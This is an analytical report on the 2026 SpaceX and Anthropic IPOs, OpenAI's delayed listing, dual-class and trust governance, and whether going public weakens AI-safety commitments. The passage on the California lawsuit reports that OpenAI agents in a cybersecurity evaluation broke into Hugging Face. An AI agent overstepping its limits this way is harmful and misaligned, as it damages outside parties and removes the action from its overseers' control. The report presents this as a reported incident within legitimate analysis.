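The charge that savers bought out insiders doesn't fit the index funds' first purchase of SpaceX shares well, because locked-up insiders couldn't sell until a month later. The funds must have bought mostly from people who had acquired shares in the IPO or on the exchange. Those sellers could have included the friends and employees who bought from SpaceX's reserve at $135 without a lock-up, but that reserve was small. The charge fits Anthropic better, because its staff were free to sell a month before the index funds are due to buy. It also fits the funds' later SpaceX purchases, which grow as insiders become free to sell.

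For an individual saver, the amounts are small. If index funds put $4.3 billion of roughly $600 billion into SpaceX, someone with $10,000 in one of them owned about $72 of SpaceX shares. If the fund paid $162 a share, the saver had lost about $13 by 4 December. Waiting longer might not have helped much, because SpaceX still traded at about $153 in early September, close to the end of the old three-month wait. The stronger objection is that index funds are supposed to accept the market's price, but their own buying can push that price up when only a few per cent of a company's shares trade.

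### The prices by early December

SpaceX shares rose quickly at first. On 16 June, their third day of trading, they closed at $211.39, still a record close and 57% above the offer price. They had fallen below the offer price by late July, recovered in August, and were slightly below it again in early December, despite the company's strong third quarter.

Anthropic's shares, by contrast, fell and then recovered. By 24 November, their fourth day of trading, they were below the $83 offer price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). They touched $73.85 that week (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). They then rose for six sessions in a row.

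| Anthropic | Closing price | Against the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | Just below |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +46% |

The closing prices for 25 and 27 November are calculated from the daily gains of 10.98% and 15.86% in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

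Nasdaq made the index announcement late on 3 December, after the sixth gain, so it didn't start this rise. Traders who knew the rules could have anticipated the announcement, but the news itself seems to have done little to raise the price. The next morning Anthropic's shares reached a record of $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻.

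| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| First close | About $161 | $97.17 |
| Highest close | $211.39 (16 June) | $121.04 (3 December) |
| Bottom of the first big fall | About $108 (5 August, close) | $73.85 (late November, during trading) |
| Early December close | $132.01 (4 December) | $121.04 (3 December) |
| Early December close against offer price | –2% | +46% |

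Anyone who bought in both IPOs had done much better with Anthropic, but its shares had been trading for only about two weeks. SpaceX shares were 20% above their offer price three weeks after listing, then fell to 20% below it a month later.

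## Why OpenAI has not listed yet

SpaceX and Anthropic shares have a public price every trading day, while the value of OpenAI's shares still depends on what a few private investors will pay. Those investors were hesitating in early December, by which time OpenAI had originally expected to be public.

### How the date slipped

| Date | Who spoke | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Press reports | As early as September 2026 |
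| 8 June | OpenAI, announcing its draft prospectus | Undecided |
| Late June | Press reports | Possibly not until 2027 |
| 19 August | Sarah Friar, finance chief, to staff | 2027, or sooner |
| 11 September | Sam Altman, to Fortune | Not 2026 |
| 4 November | Greg Brockman, at a conference | Ready in 2027 |
| 1 December | Financial Times | First half of 2027 |

In June, OpenAI said the draft "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Less than three weeks later, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards a 2027 listing. SpaceX's IPO was a top consideration because SpaceX's shares had jumped at first and then tumbled, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

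Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). OpenAI was putting off a listing that it had not announced or set a date for, and it had not held pre-IPO meetings with investors.

Two people familiar with Friar's August remarks told CNBC that she said OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if it kept growing fast. Three weeks later Altman ruled out 2026. In November Brockman said OpenAI would be ready in 2027, which is not a commitment to list that year. Kitson reports that OpenAI wanted more private money in case the 2027 listing slipped.

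### What the confidential filing commits OpenAI to

The filing commits OpenAI to very little. A company with a draft under confidential review hasn't offered any shares, can drop the plan without a public explanation, and has no deadline to list. Reddit, for example, announced a confidential draft in December 2021 and didn't list until March 2024.

The age of its accounts places a practical limit on when OpenAI can list. Under the SEC's usual rules, the latest figures in a prospectus can be at most about four and a half months old when the sale goes ahead. If OpenAI's June draft contained accounts to the end of March, they were out of date by mid-August. Accounts to the end of September can be used until mid-February 2027, after which a company listing for the first time needs audited accounts for all of 2026.

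OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus by about the third week of January to list on its September figures, assuming it moved as fast as its rivals. If it publishes later, investors will see audited results for the full year before it lists. That would help them, because almost everything outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks.

### Money and price

OpenAI's executives say they are waiting mainly because the company doesn't need the money yet and has safety work to do. According to leaks, Altman also wants a higher price. Analysts and investors also point to OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's lead in revenue.

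In August, Friar told staff that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility over when to list, and called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise", according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). This seems right for 2026. The Information reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year. At that rate, $122 billion would last more than two and a half years, although OpenAI expects to burn much more in future.

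Six weeks after Friar spoke, however, OpenAI was seeking more money. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding*, reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, described the funding as a bridge to the IPO and quoted Altman as wanting to "get our feet under us" before listing.

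The fundraising went badly almost from the start. Early reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, which made the asking price about 20 times revenue. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that revenue was closer to $50 billion, which made the same price 28 times revenue. Then AI shares fell. By the end of October, some investors had cut their commitments and OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

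Kitson reports that OpenAI was trying to finish the round before Anthropic went public, but it didn't manage to. Reports differ on how much it had raised by then. 虎嗅网's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites a Bloomberg figure of about $11 billion on 6 November, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a CNBC figure of $15 billion on 12 November. The higher figure may include promises as well as completed investments, because the Financial Times still put the amount secured at about $11 billion on 1 December.

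Anthropic's debut made it harder for OpenAI to raise the rest of its funding round. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a newspaper report that cited six people familiar with the fundraising. OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that closing the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Expected participants include SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

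Altman has therefore got more than the $1 trillion valuation he reportedly wanted, but at $1.25 trillion, $11 billion buys less than 1% of OpenAI. In an IPO, OpenAI would have to find buyers for far more shares, and two investors told the Financial Times that it may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improves.

A higher price is also worth less to OpenAI than it might seem. If OpenAI raised $80 billion in an IPO, the new investors would own 8.6% of the company at its March valuation of $852 billion, or 7.4% at $1 trillion. Waiting for $1 trillion would therefore let the existing owners keep about 1.2% more of OpenAI, worth roughly $13 billion. OpenAI lost slightly more than that in the third quarter. The price would matter more if OpenAI sold shares to raise most of the $600 billion it expects to burn.

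### Safety and the California lawsuit

Altman told Fortune in September that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that the company had discussed pausing when it reached new levels of capability. He said he was happy to do this work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

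SpaceX's shares fell nearly 14% in a day after it reported higher AI spending. A listed laboratory that paused training of its best model for three months could see a similar fall, and expecting one might make its executives less willing to pause. OpenAI's private investors would also lose money from a pause, but they would not see the loss in a share price the same afternoon.

The timing makes safety look more like an additional reason than the original one. Reports of a delay to 2027 came out in June, before the incidents that caused most of the alarm. In August Friar still thought a 2026 listing was possible, depending on growth. Dario Amodei also called for slower AI development on the day Fortune published Altman's remarks, and took Anthropic public ten weeks later, so he evidently thought a listing was compatible with slowing down.

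The best-known of those incidents was in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that it was serious but not answering the allegation about its safeguards.

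The lawsuit can't have caused the delay, because Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months earlier. The accounts of OpenAI's stalled fundraising also don't mention the lawsuit among investors' worries, which were mainly about price, spending and Anthropic. The break-in itself may have had some influence, since Ma gives it as background to Altman's remarks.

OpenAI will have to describe the case, if it is still pending, and Musk's appeal in its prospectus. Neither would obviously prevent an IPO, but going public would add a legal risk. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems after the listing and the shares fell, shareholders could sue, claiming that OpenAI hadn't warned them properly. This gives OpenAI a reason to get its agents under control before listing, though it hasn't publicly cited that reason.

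### Losses and Anthropic's lead

Before SpaceX listed, OpenAI was rumoured to be planning to raise $100 billion in an IPO. The analyst Gil Luria told IFR, a capital markets publication, at the time that such a large sale would be complex and that OpenAI's "enormous structural operating losses" would complicate it further. SpaceX and Anthropic have since shown that investors can absorb sales of nearly that size, but neither was losing nearly as much relative to its revenue when it listed.

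A delay of a few months could improve the trend in OpenAI's losses. They shrank relative to revenue in the third quarter, and another two quarters like that would make a roadshow easier. OpenAI would still be unprofitable when it listed, as it doesn't expect a profit until 2030.

Waiting has done little to close OpenAI's revenue gap with Anthropic. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 59% of Anthropic's, up from 58% in the second quarter. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half, so the gap widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

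OpenAI is more optimistic about next year. It has told investors to expect revenue to triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. It told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying.

The 2026 figure implies revenue of just over $12 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% more than in the third. To reach $105 billion the following year, revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter. OpenAI grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but by only about 12% in the second. If growth does speed up again, investors will be able to see some of it before a listing in the first half of 2027, which is a good reason to wait, though they would also see if it doesn't.

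### What waiting costs

Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, fell by as much as 13% in June on reports of a delay, their sharpest one-day drop in months. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had bet that a listing was close. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped.

SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, according to 虎嗅网. Lenders usually want more collateral when the existing collateral loses value, so a lower OpenAI valuation could force SoftBank to find cash just as OpenAI was asking it for more. Oracle is exposed through a computing contract with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion. The extra interest that investors demand on Oracle's bonds has risen by 1.78 percentage points.

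This dependence on a few backers is an old problem. Luria said OpenAI's previous fundraising had relied primarily on SoftBank, and took this as a sign that few investors were willing to participate. The $122 billion round in March was good evidence against that view. The difficulty of raising $20 billion in the autumn suggests that few investors are willing again, or that many of the willing ones now own as much of OpenAI as they want.

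The delay also hurts staff, because they usually can't sell their shares unless OpenAI arranges it. An engineer with offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic can look up the price of Anthropic's shares and will eventually be able to sell them on the exchange. To compete, OpenAI probably has to offer more shares or more cash. Some of OpenAI's leaders left over the summer, which made some investors nervous, but nothing in the reports connects the departures with the delayed IPO.

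Listed shares are also useful for buying companies. SpaceX, for example, used its stock to buy Cursor. OpenAI can offer its unlisted shares, but the seller first has to decide whether to accept OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation.

The biggest drawback of waiting may be the change in the market. If OpenAI had listed in September, within weeks of the S&P 500's record on 6 October, it would have raised tens of billions of dollars before AI shares fell, and its new shareholders would have taken the losses. Nobody knew this in June, and waiting could still prove the better choice if the market recovers. Listing in the first half of 2027 has another drawback, because some large SpaceX investors become free to sell from February and Musk in June. Anthropic's insiders may also be free to sell by mid-May, if most of their lock-ups last the customary 180 days.

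### Is it worse to go second?

OpenAI seems to have cared about the timing of Anthropic's listing. It hurried a private fundraising that autumn to get ahead of it, although Friar told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first because "we are running our own race."

The opposing view is that whoever lists first sets the price for everyone else. 虎嗅网 argues that investors used to pay a large premium for OpenAI because they had nothing comparable to buy, and that Anthropic's IPO gave them a public price to compare it with. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites an investor in both companies who told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was also well below the $2 trillion some had expected, which made OpenAI's price harder to justify.

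But a public price moves every day. This is what OpenAI would be worth if investors paid the same multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue for it as for Anthropic:

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's value | Multiple | OpenAI at that multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low in late November) | $1.33 trillion | 20 | $790 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $880 billion |
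| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | $2.19 trillion | 32 | $1.29 trillion |

When Anthropic set its offer price, a comparison between the two companies made OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion look far too high. Two weeks later, the same comparison implied a value slightly above that price. The last column probably overstates OpenAI's value, since investors would probably pay a lower multiple for a company that loses so much more. Still, the comparison with Anthropic, which hurt OpenAI's fundraising in November, could help its IPO in the spring.

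Some outsiders see an advantage in waiting. The analyst Avery Marquez said on the day of Anthropic's debut that OpenAI should probably wait until 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (2026). OpenAI has now seen investors punish SpaceX for unexpected spending and Anthropic raise its price after starting with a cautious range. Friar can use both lessons when she decides how much to say about future spending and where to set the initial price range.

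The Financial Times also thought it "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window to become the industry leader", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had only recently changed places. It suspected that OpenAI feared becoming the Lyft to Anthropic's Uber, or the Pepsi to its Coca-Cola.

Going second seems to have hurt OpenAI mainly because its finances looked worse beside Anthropic's. If OpenAI had gone public in September, investors would have made the same comparison when Anthropic's prospectus appeared a month or so later, and OpenAI's shares would probably have fallen, but it would already have raised the money. By the time OpenAI holds a roadshow in 2027, Anthropic will probably have reported at least one more quarter, and investors will use those results to value OpenAI.

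## Who controls the companies and what listing does to safety commitments

Altman wanted OpenAI to stay private for now so that it could make decisions its shareholders might dislike. SpaceX and Anthropic kept most of that freedom when they listed. Their public shareholders can vote, read the accounts and sell their shares, but can't outvote the founders.

### What SpaceX's shareholders can do

The Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each, while the Class B shares owned by Musk and a small group of other insiders carry ten. Axios, citing the prospectus, reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the IPO.

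Musk could hold 85% of the votes while owning about 36% of the shares. Suppose SpaceX had 100 shares. If Musk owned 36 Class B shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else owned 64 Class A shares, with one vote each, he would have 360 of the 424 votes. He would keep a majority as long as he owned more than one share in eleven, all Class B.

Musk owns more than the 36% minimum because some of his shares are Class A and other insiders own some of the Class B. To Vima put his stake after the IPO at 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes. His votes also include shares he hasn't earned yet. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, points out that the 1.3 billion restricted shares in his pay awards already come with voting rights, including the billion that depend on a colony on Mars.

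Class B holders elect a majority of SpaceX's board on their own, and all shareholders vote together on the other directors. Musk controls both votes. If he sold enough stock to lose his overall majority, he could still choose most of the directors through Class B. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he can't be fired without his own consent, as Sen, Kerber and McGee wrote for Reuters.

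Shareholders who lose a vote can often go to court, but SpaceX has made that difficult too. A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed a company can normally sue on its behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. SpaceX allows these suits only from plaintiffs who hold at least 3% of its shares. At the offer price, 3% was worth about $53 billion, more than 60% of the value of the stock SpaceX sold in its IPO. Because SpaceX is a Texas company, its directors and officers are liable only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or knowingly breaking the law. SpaceX has also adopted the state's limits on shareholder proposals, which let a company ignore proposals from anyone with neither $1 million of stock nor 3% of the votes.

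SpaceX investors who think the prospectus misled them mostly have to go to private arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that the company's rules recreate a federal securities case in arbitration, except for the class action. That exception matters most to small investors, because a class action would combine thousands of claims that are each too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Someone who bought 100 shares at $135, for example, had lost about $2,700 when the price fell to $108 in August. SpaceX admitted in its prospectus that these rules may raise the cost of claims and discourage people from bringing them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

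Large investors objected before the sale. CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and two New York officials wrote to SpaceX after reading press reports about its plans. According to Fortune (2026), the published prospectus contained every provision they had criticised. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, also objected that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in the company (CII, 2026). Bruce Herbert, an investor quoted by Sen and colleagues, called the result "unprecedented in terms of creating a total lack of accountability".

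Investors still ordered nearly four times as many shares as SpaceX had for sale, and past buyers of dual-class shares have done well. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Jay Ritter's finding that dual-class technology IPOs since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. Dual-class shares may simply be more common at strong companies, because founders whose companies are in great demand can insist on keeping control, so the returns don't prove that limiting shareholders' power helps a company.

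### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One each, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
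| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share that Anthropic can't dilute by issuing new stock, so the founders' 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company between them if promised shares are counted, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would keep their majority after giving those shares away, whereas Musk would eventually lose his overall majority if he gave away enough of his.

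Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the votes of Class A shareholders will not usually change any result. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, in which case its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders have less power over their board than Musk has over SpaceX's. They choose only a minority of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". It exists to help the company balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees can remove the directors they elect, and a majority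 of directors could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive.

Four of the five trustee seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

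The trust has also been slow to use its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats in early October but had filled only three. The two Amodeis and a director elected by investors held three others. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote, so he could have settled any three-to-three tie in his own favour.

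The trust can lose its power too, but outsiders can't see exactly how because the agreement that governs it isn't public. loops found nothing in Anthropic's pre-IPO certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

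The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, very probably exist for this purpose. If so, neither outside investors nor the founders alone could remove the trust, but the founders and staff together could. Both groups own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they might profit from removing this check on profit-seeking.

Public shareholders do have one legal right that SpaceX's shareholders lack in practice. Under Delaware law, investors who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance their different duties. That stake is far larger than a typical small investor's, but a tiny fraction of SpaceX's $53 billion threshold. Only shareholders can sue, so a member of the public harmed by the company can't, even though the directors are supposed to weigh that person's interests.

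### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation alone has had the right to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Its control of the board comes from these special rights, since it owned only 26% of the shares after the restructuring.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring but let it go ahead on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also order the company to hold back a model.

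On paper, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's directors have to weigh safety against profit while OpenAI's have to leave profit out. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and the foundation's powers come on top of that status, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". The weak point is that the same people filled nearly all the seats on both boards when OpenAI adopted the structure, so the foundation's directors would mostly have had to overrule themselves to use those powers.

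OpenAI hasn't yet said what voting rights public shareholders will have. If the foundation keeps its right to appoint all the directors, buyers of OpenAI shares won't elect any.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI before its IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the board | Musk, through Class B | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The OpenAI Foundation, which elects all of it |
| Does that body or person gain from a higher share price? | Yes | No | Yes, through the foundation's own shares |
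| Can public shareholders outvote the founders? | No | No | Not yet known |

The second row is a point in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's foundation is a charity that owns a large part of the company. It has more to give away when the shares rise, so it has a financial interest in any decision to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic's trust has no such stake.

### What investors learn about AI risk

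In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle the risk that "we might cause the end of civilization". A prospectus has to list any risk that could seriously hurt the investment, which would include human extinction.

Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) also reports a warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The insurance warning is more useful to investors because it bears on who would pay. If a model helped cause $5 trillion of damage, the claims would exhaust Anthropic's insurance and then its assets. Shareholders could lose their entire investment but no more, and the victims would bear the remaining losses. Investors who care only about their returns therefore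 have too little reason to worry about the very worst outcomes.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend, as ordinary engineering. He also thought Anthropic had understated its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Critics more often accuse companies of exaggerating their good intentions.

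He also pointed to a passage that may worry safety researchers more. In it, Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

The filing also gives outsiders new information about misuse. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or other terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the nine months to September, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Customers can break the terms in many ways, and most violations may be harmless, but the revenue gives Anthropic a financial reason to enforce its rules gently.

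In its prospectus, SpaceX presents a risk to humanity as a reason to buy its shares. It argues for settling other planets because staying on Earth exposes people to "existential threats that are unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale". The document has almost 40 pages of risk factors, and the main dispute over AI in it concerned the people who had left xAI.

### The missing co-founders

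Most of xAI's co-founders left between February, when SpaceX took it over, and late March. Musk wrote on social media in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". On 16 June, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing mentioned neither fact, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

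SOC advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions and owns no SpaceX shares. According to National Law Review, it had warned in an earlier letter that investors would lose "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" that corporate governance has relied on for half a century.

SOC's complaint said SpaceX should have told investors about the departures and discussed whether they called for an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth their recorded value. The merger had valued xAI at $250 billion, and much of the value of a young AI laboratory lies in its researchers.

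The accounting point is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX never had $250 billion of xAI on its books to write down. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX had to record xAI's assets at their existing book value, not at the merger price. The disclosure point is stronger. SpaceX warned investors that integrating acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming" and mentioned "changes in personnel" in its AI work, but a reader wouldn't guess from those phrases that most of the founders had left. However, Musk's post was public, and professional investors who follow AI would have known about the departures.

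SpaceX didn't immediately respond to questions about the letter, and the SEC said it didn't comment on specific companies. The letter came too late to help anyone who had bought in the IPO, and any buyers who wanted to sue over the omission would face SpaceX's arbitration rules.

### The argument that listing weakens safety

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, called the competition for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Private companies also compete for investors, so this is an argument against listing only if public investors make matters worse. There are three main reasons to think they might.

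Public companies report results every quarter. If Anthropic spends six extra weeks testing a model, it may lose revenue that investors will notice in its next report, but nobody will notice an accident that the testing prevented. In a 2005 survey of more than 400 American finance executives, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that about four-fifths would cut discretionary spending, such as research, to meet an earnings target. Safety research is easy to cut because customers don't pay for it directly.

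The founders of SpaceX and Anthropic can ignore investor pressure because shareholders can't remove them. Musk did so when he raised AI spending further after investors punished SpaceX for it in August. But he used that freedom to build AI faster. Founders with protected control can put safety first or last, and shareholders who want more caution can't make them take it.

Even a founder who can't be fired has reasons to care about the share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and will probably need to sell more shares to pay for compute. If the price falls by half, the company has to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

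The second worry is staff wealth. At $121 a share, each of Anthropic's co-founders holds about $29 billion of stock and would still have nearly $6 billion after giving away 80%. Ordinary employees have much less, but many probably hold shares worth far more than their salaries. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may hesitate to say so if a delay could cost her as much money as a house.

The best example of this pressure is from November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, then an unlisted company, fired Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt, though many also supported him for other reasons. The board had all the formal power it needed to remove him and still had to take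 him back, which is a warning for Anthropic's trust.

Listing could even reduce this pressure. Staff at a private company often have most of their wealth in shares they can't sell, and may lose some of it if they leave. Once they can sell on an exchange, they can put the money elsewhere, and a researcher who is already rich can afford to resign in protest, which may not benefit the laboratory. In 2015 the economist Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Going public lowered the quality of a company's own research by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited its patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. A laboratory's safety team could shrink for the same reasons, though Bernstein didn't study safety.

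Finally, shareholders might sue. If Anthropic announced it was shelving its best model because of a problem, its shares fell by a third, and investors then learned that it had known about the problem for months, lawyers would quickly file a claim. Directors who fear such suits may prefer decisions that look commercially normal.

A suit that accused Anthropic only of spending too much on safety would have little chance, because its directors are legally required to consider more than profit. Suits over concealment would be stronger, and could help safety. A private laboratory can often keep a dangerous incident quiet, but a listed one that does so while telling investors that its safeguards work risks paying damages. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, expects listing to bring more accountability, and cites Deutsche Bank's view that it will "finally illuminate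 the business models" of the laboratories.

Disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, though. A company has to report a safety failure that could affect the value of its shares, but it may not have to report one that worries researchers and not customers. Fear of lawsuits can also make disclosures less useful, since lawyers prefer long lists of vague warnings to one specific admission. The threat of lawsuits is weaker at SpaceX, where shareholders can't easily go to court to demand faster growth or to punish concealment.

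Defenders of listing also argue that some of the money raised can pay for safety research. This is a weak argument for Anthropic, which had $131.7 billion before it sold any shares to the public, and SpaceX is spending most of its money on data centres and other capital projects. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. A listing makes such shares easier to sell. But the fund's value also rises and falls with the share price, so even the charitable part of the company benefits from growth.

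### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, while the SEC was reviewing Anthropic's draft prospectus, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

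Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. It outlined a law based on risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on recursive self-improvement and rules on the pace of frontier AI in general. Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

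Anthropic's support for slowing the AI race is open to the charge of self-interest. Karpf noted that the company was winning that race, and that it was preparing its IPO while telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company proportionately more than one with $17 billion of revenue a quarter. Investors can also read a warning that AI could become dangerously powerful as a claim that the product works.

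Anthropic's prospectus gave the critics some support. Mowshowitz read it to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other measures only if the whole industry did. On that reading, Anthropic's promise to slow down requires very little of it until its competitors agree to do the same.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles. He describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He also argues against relying on companies like his own, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the November essay as a warning not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

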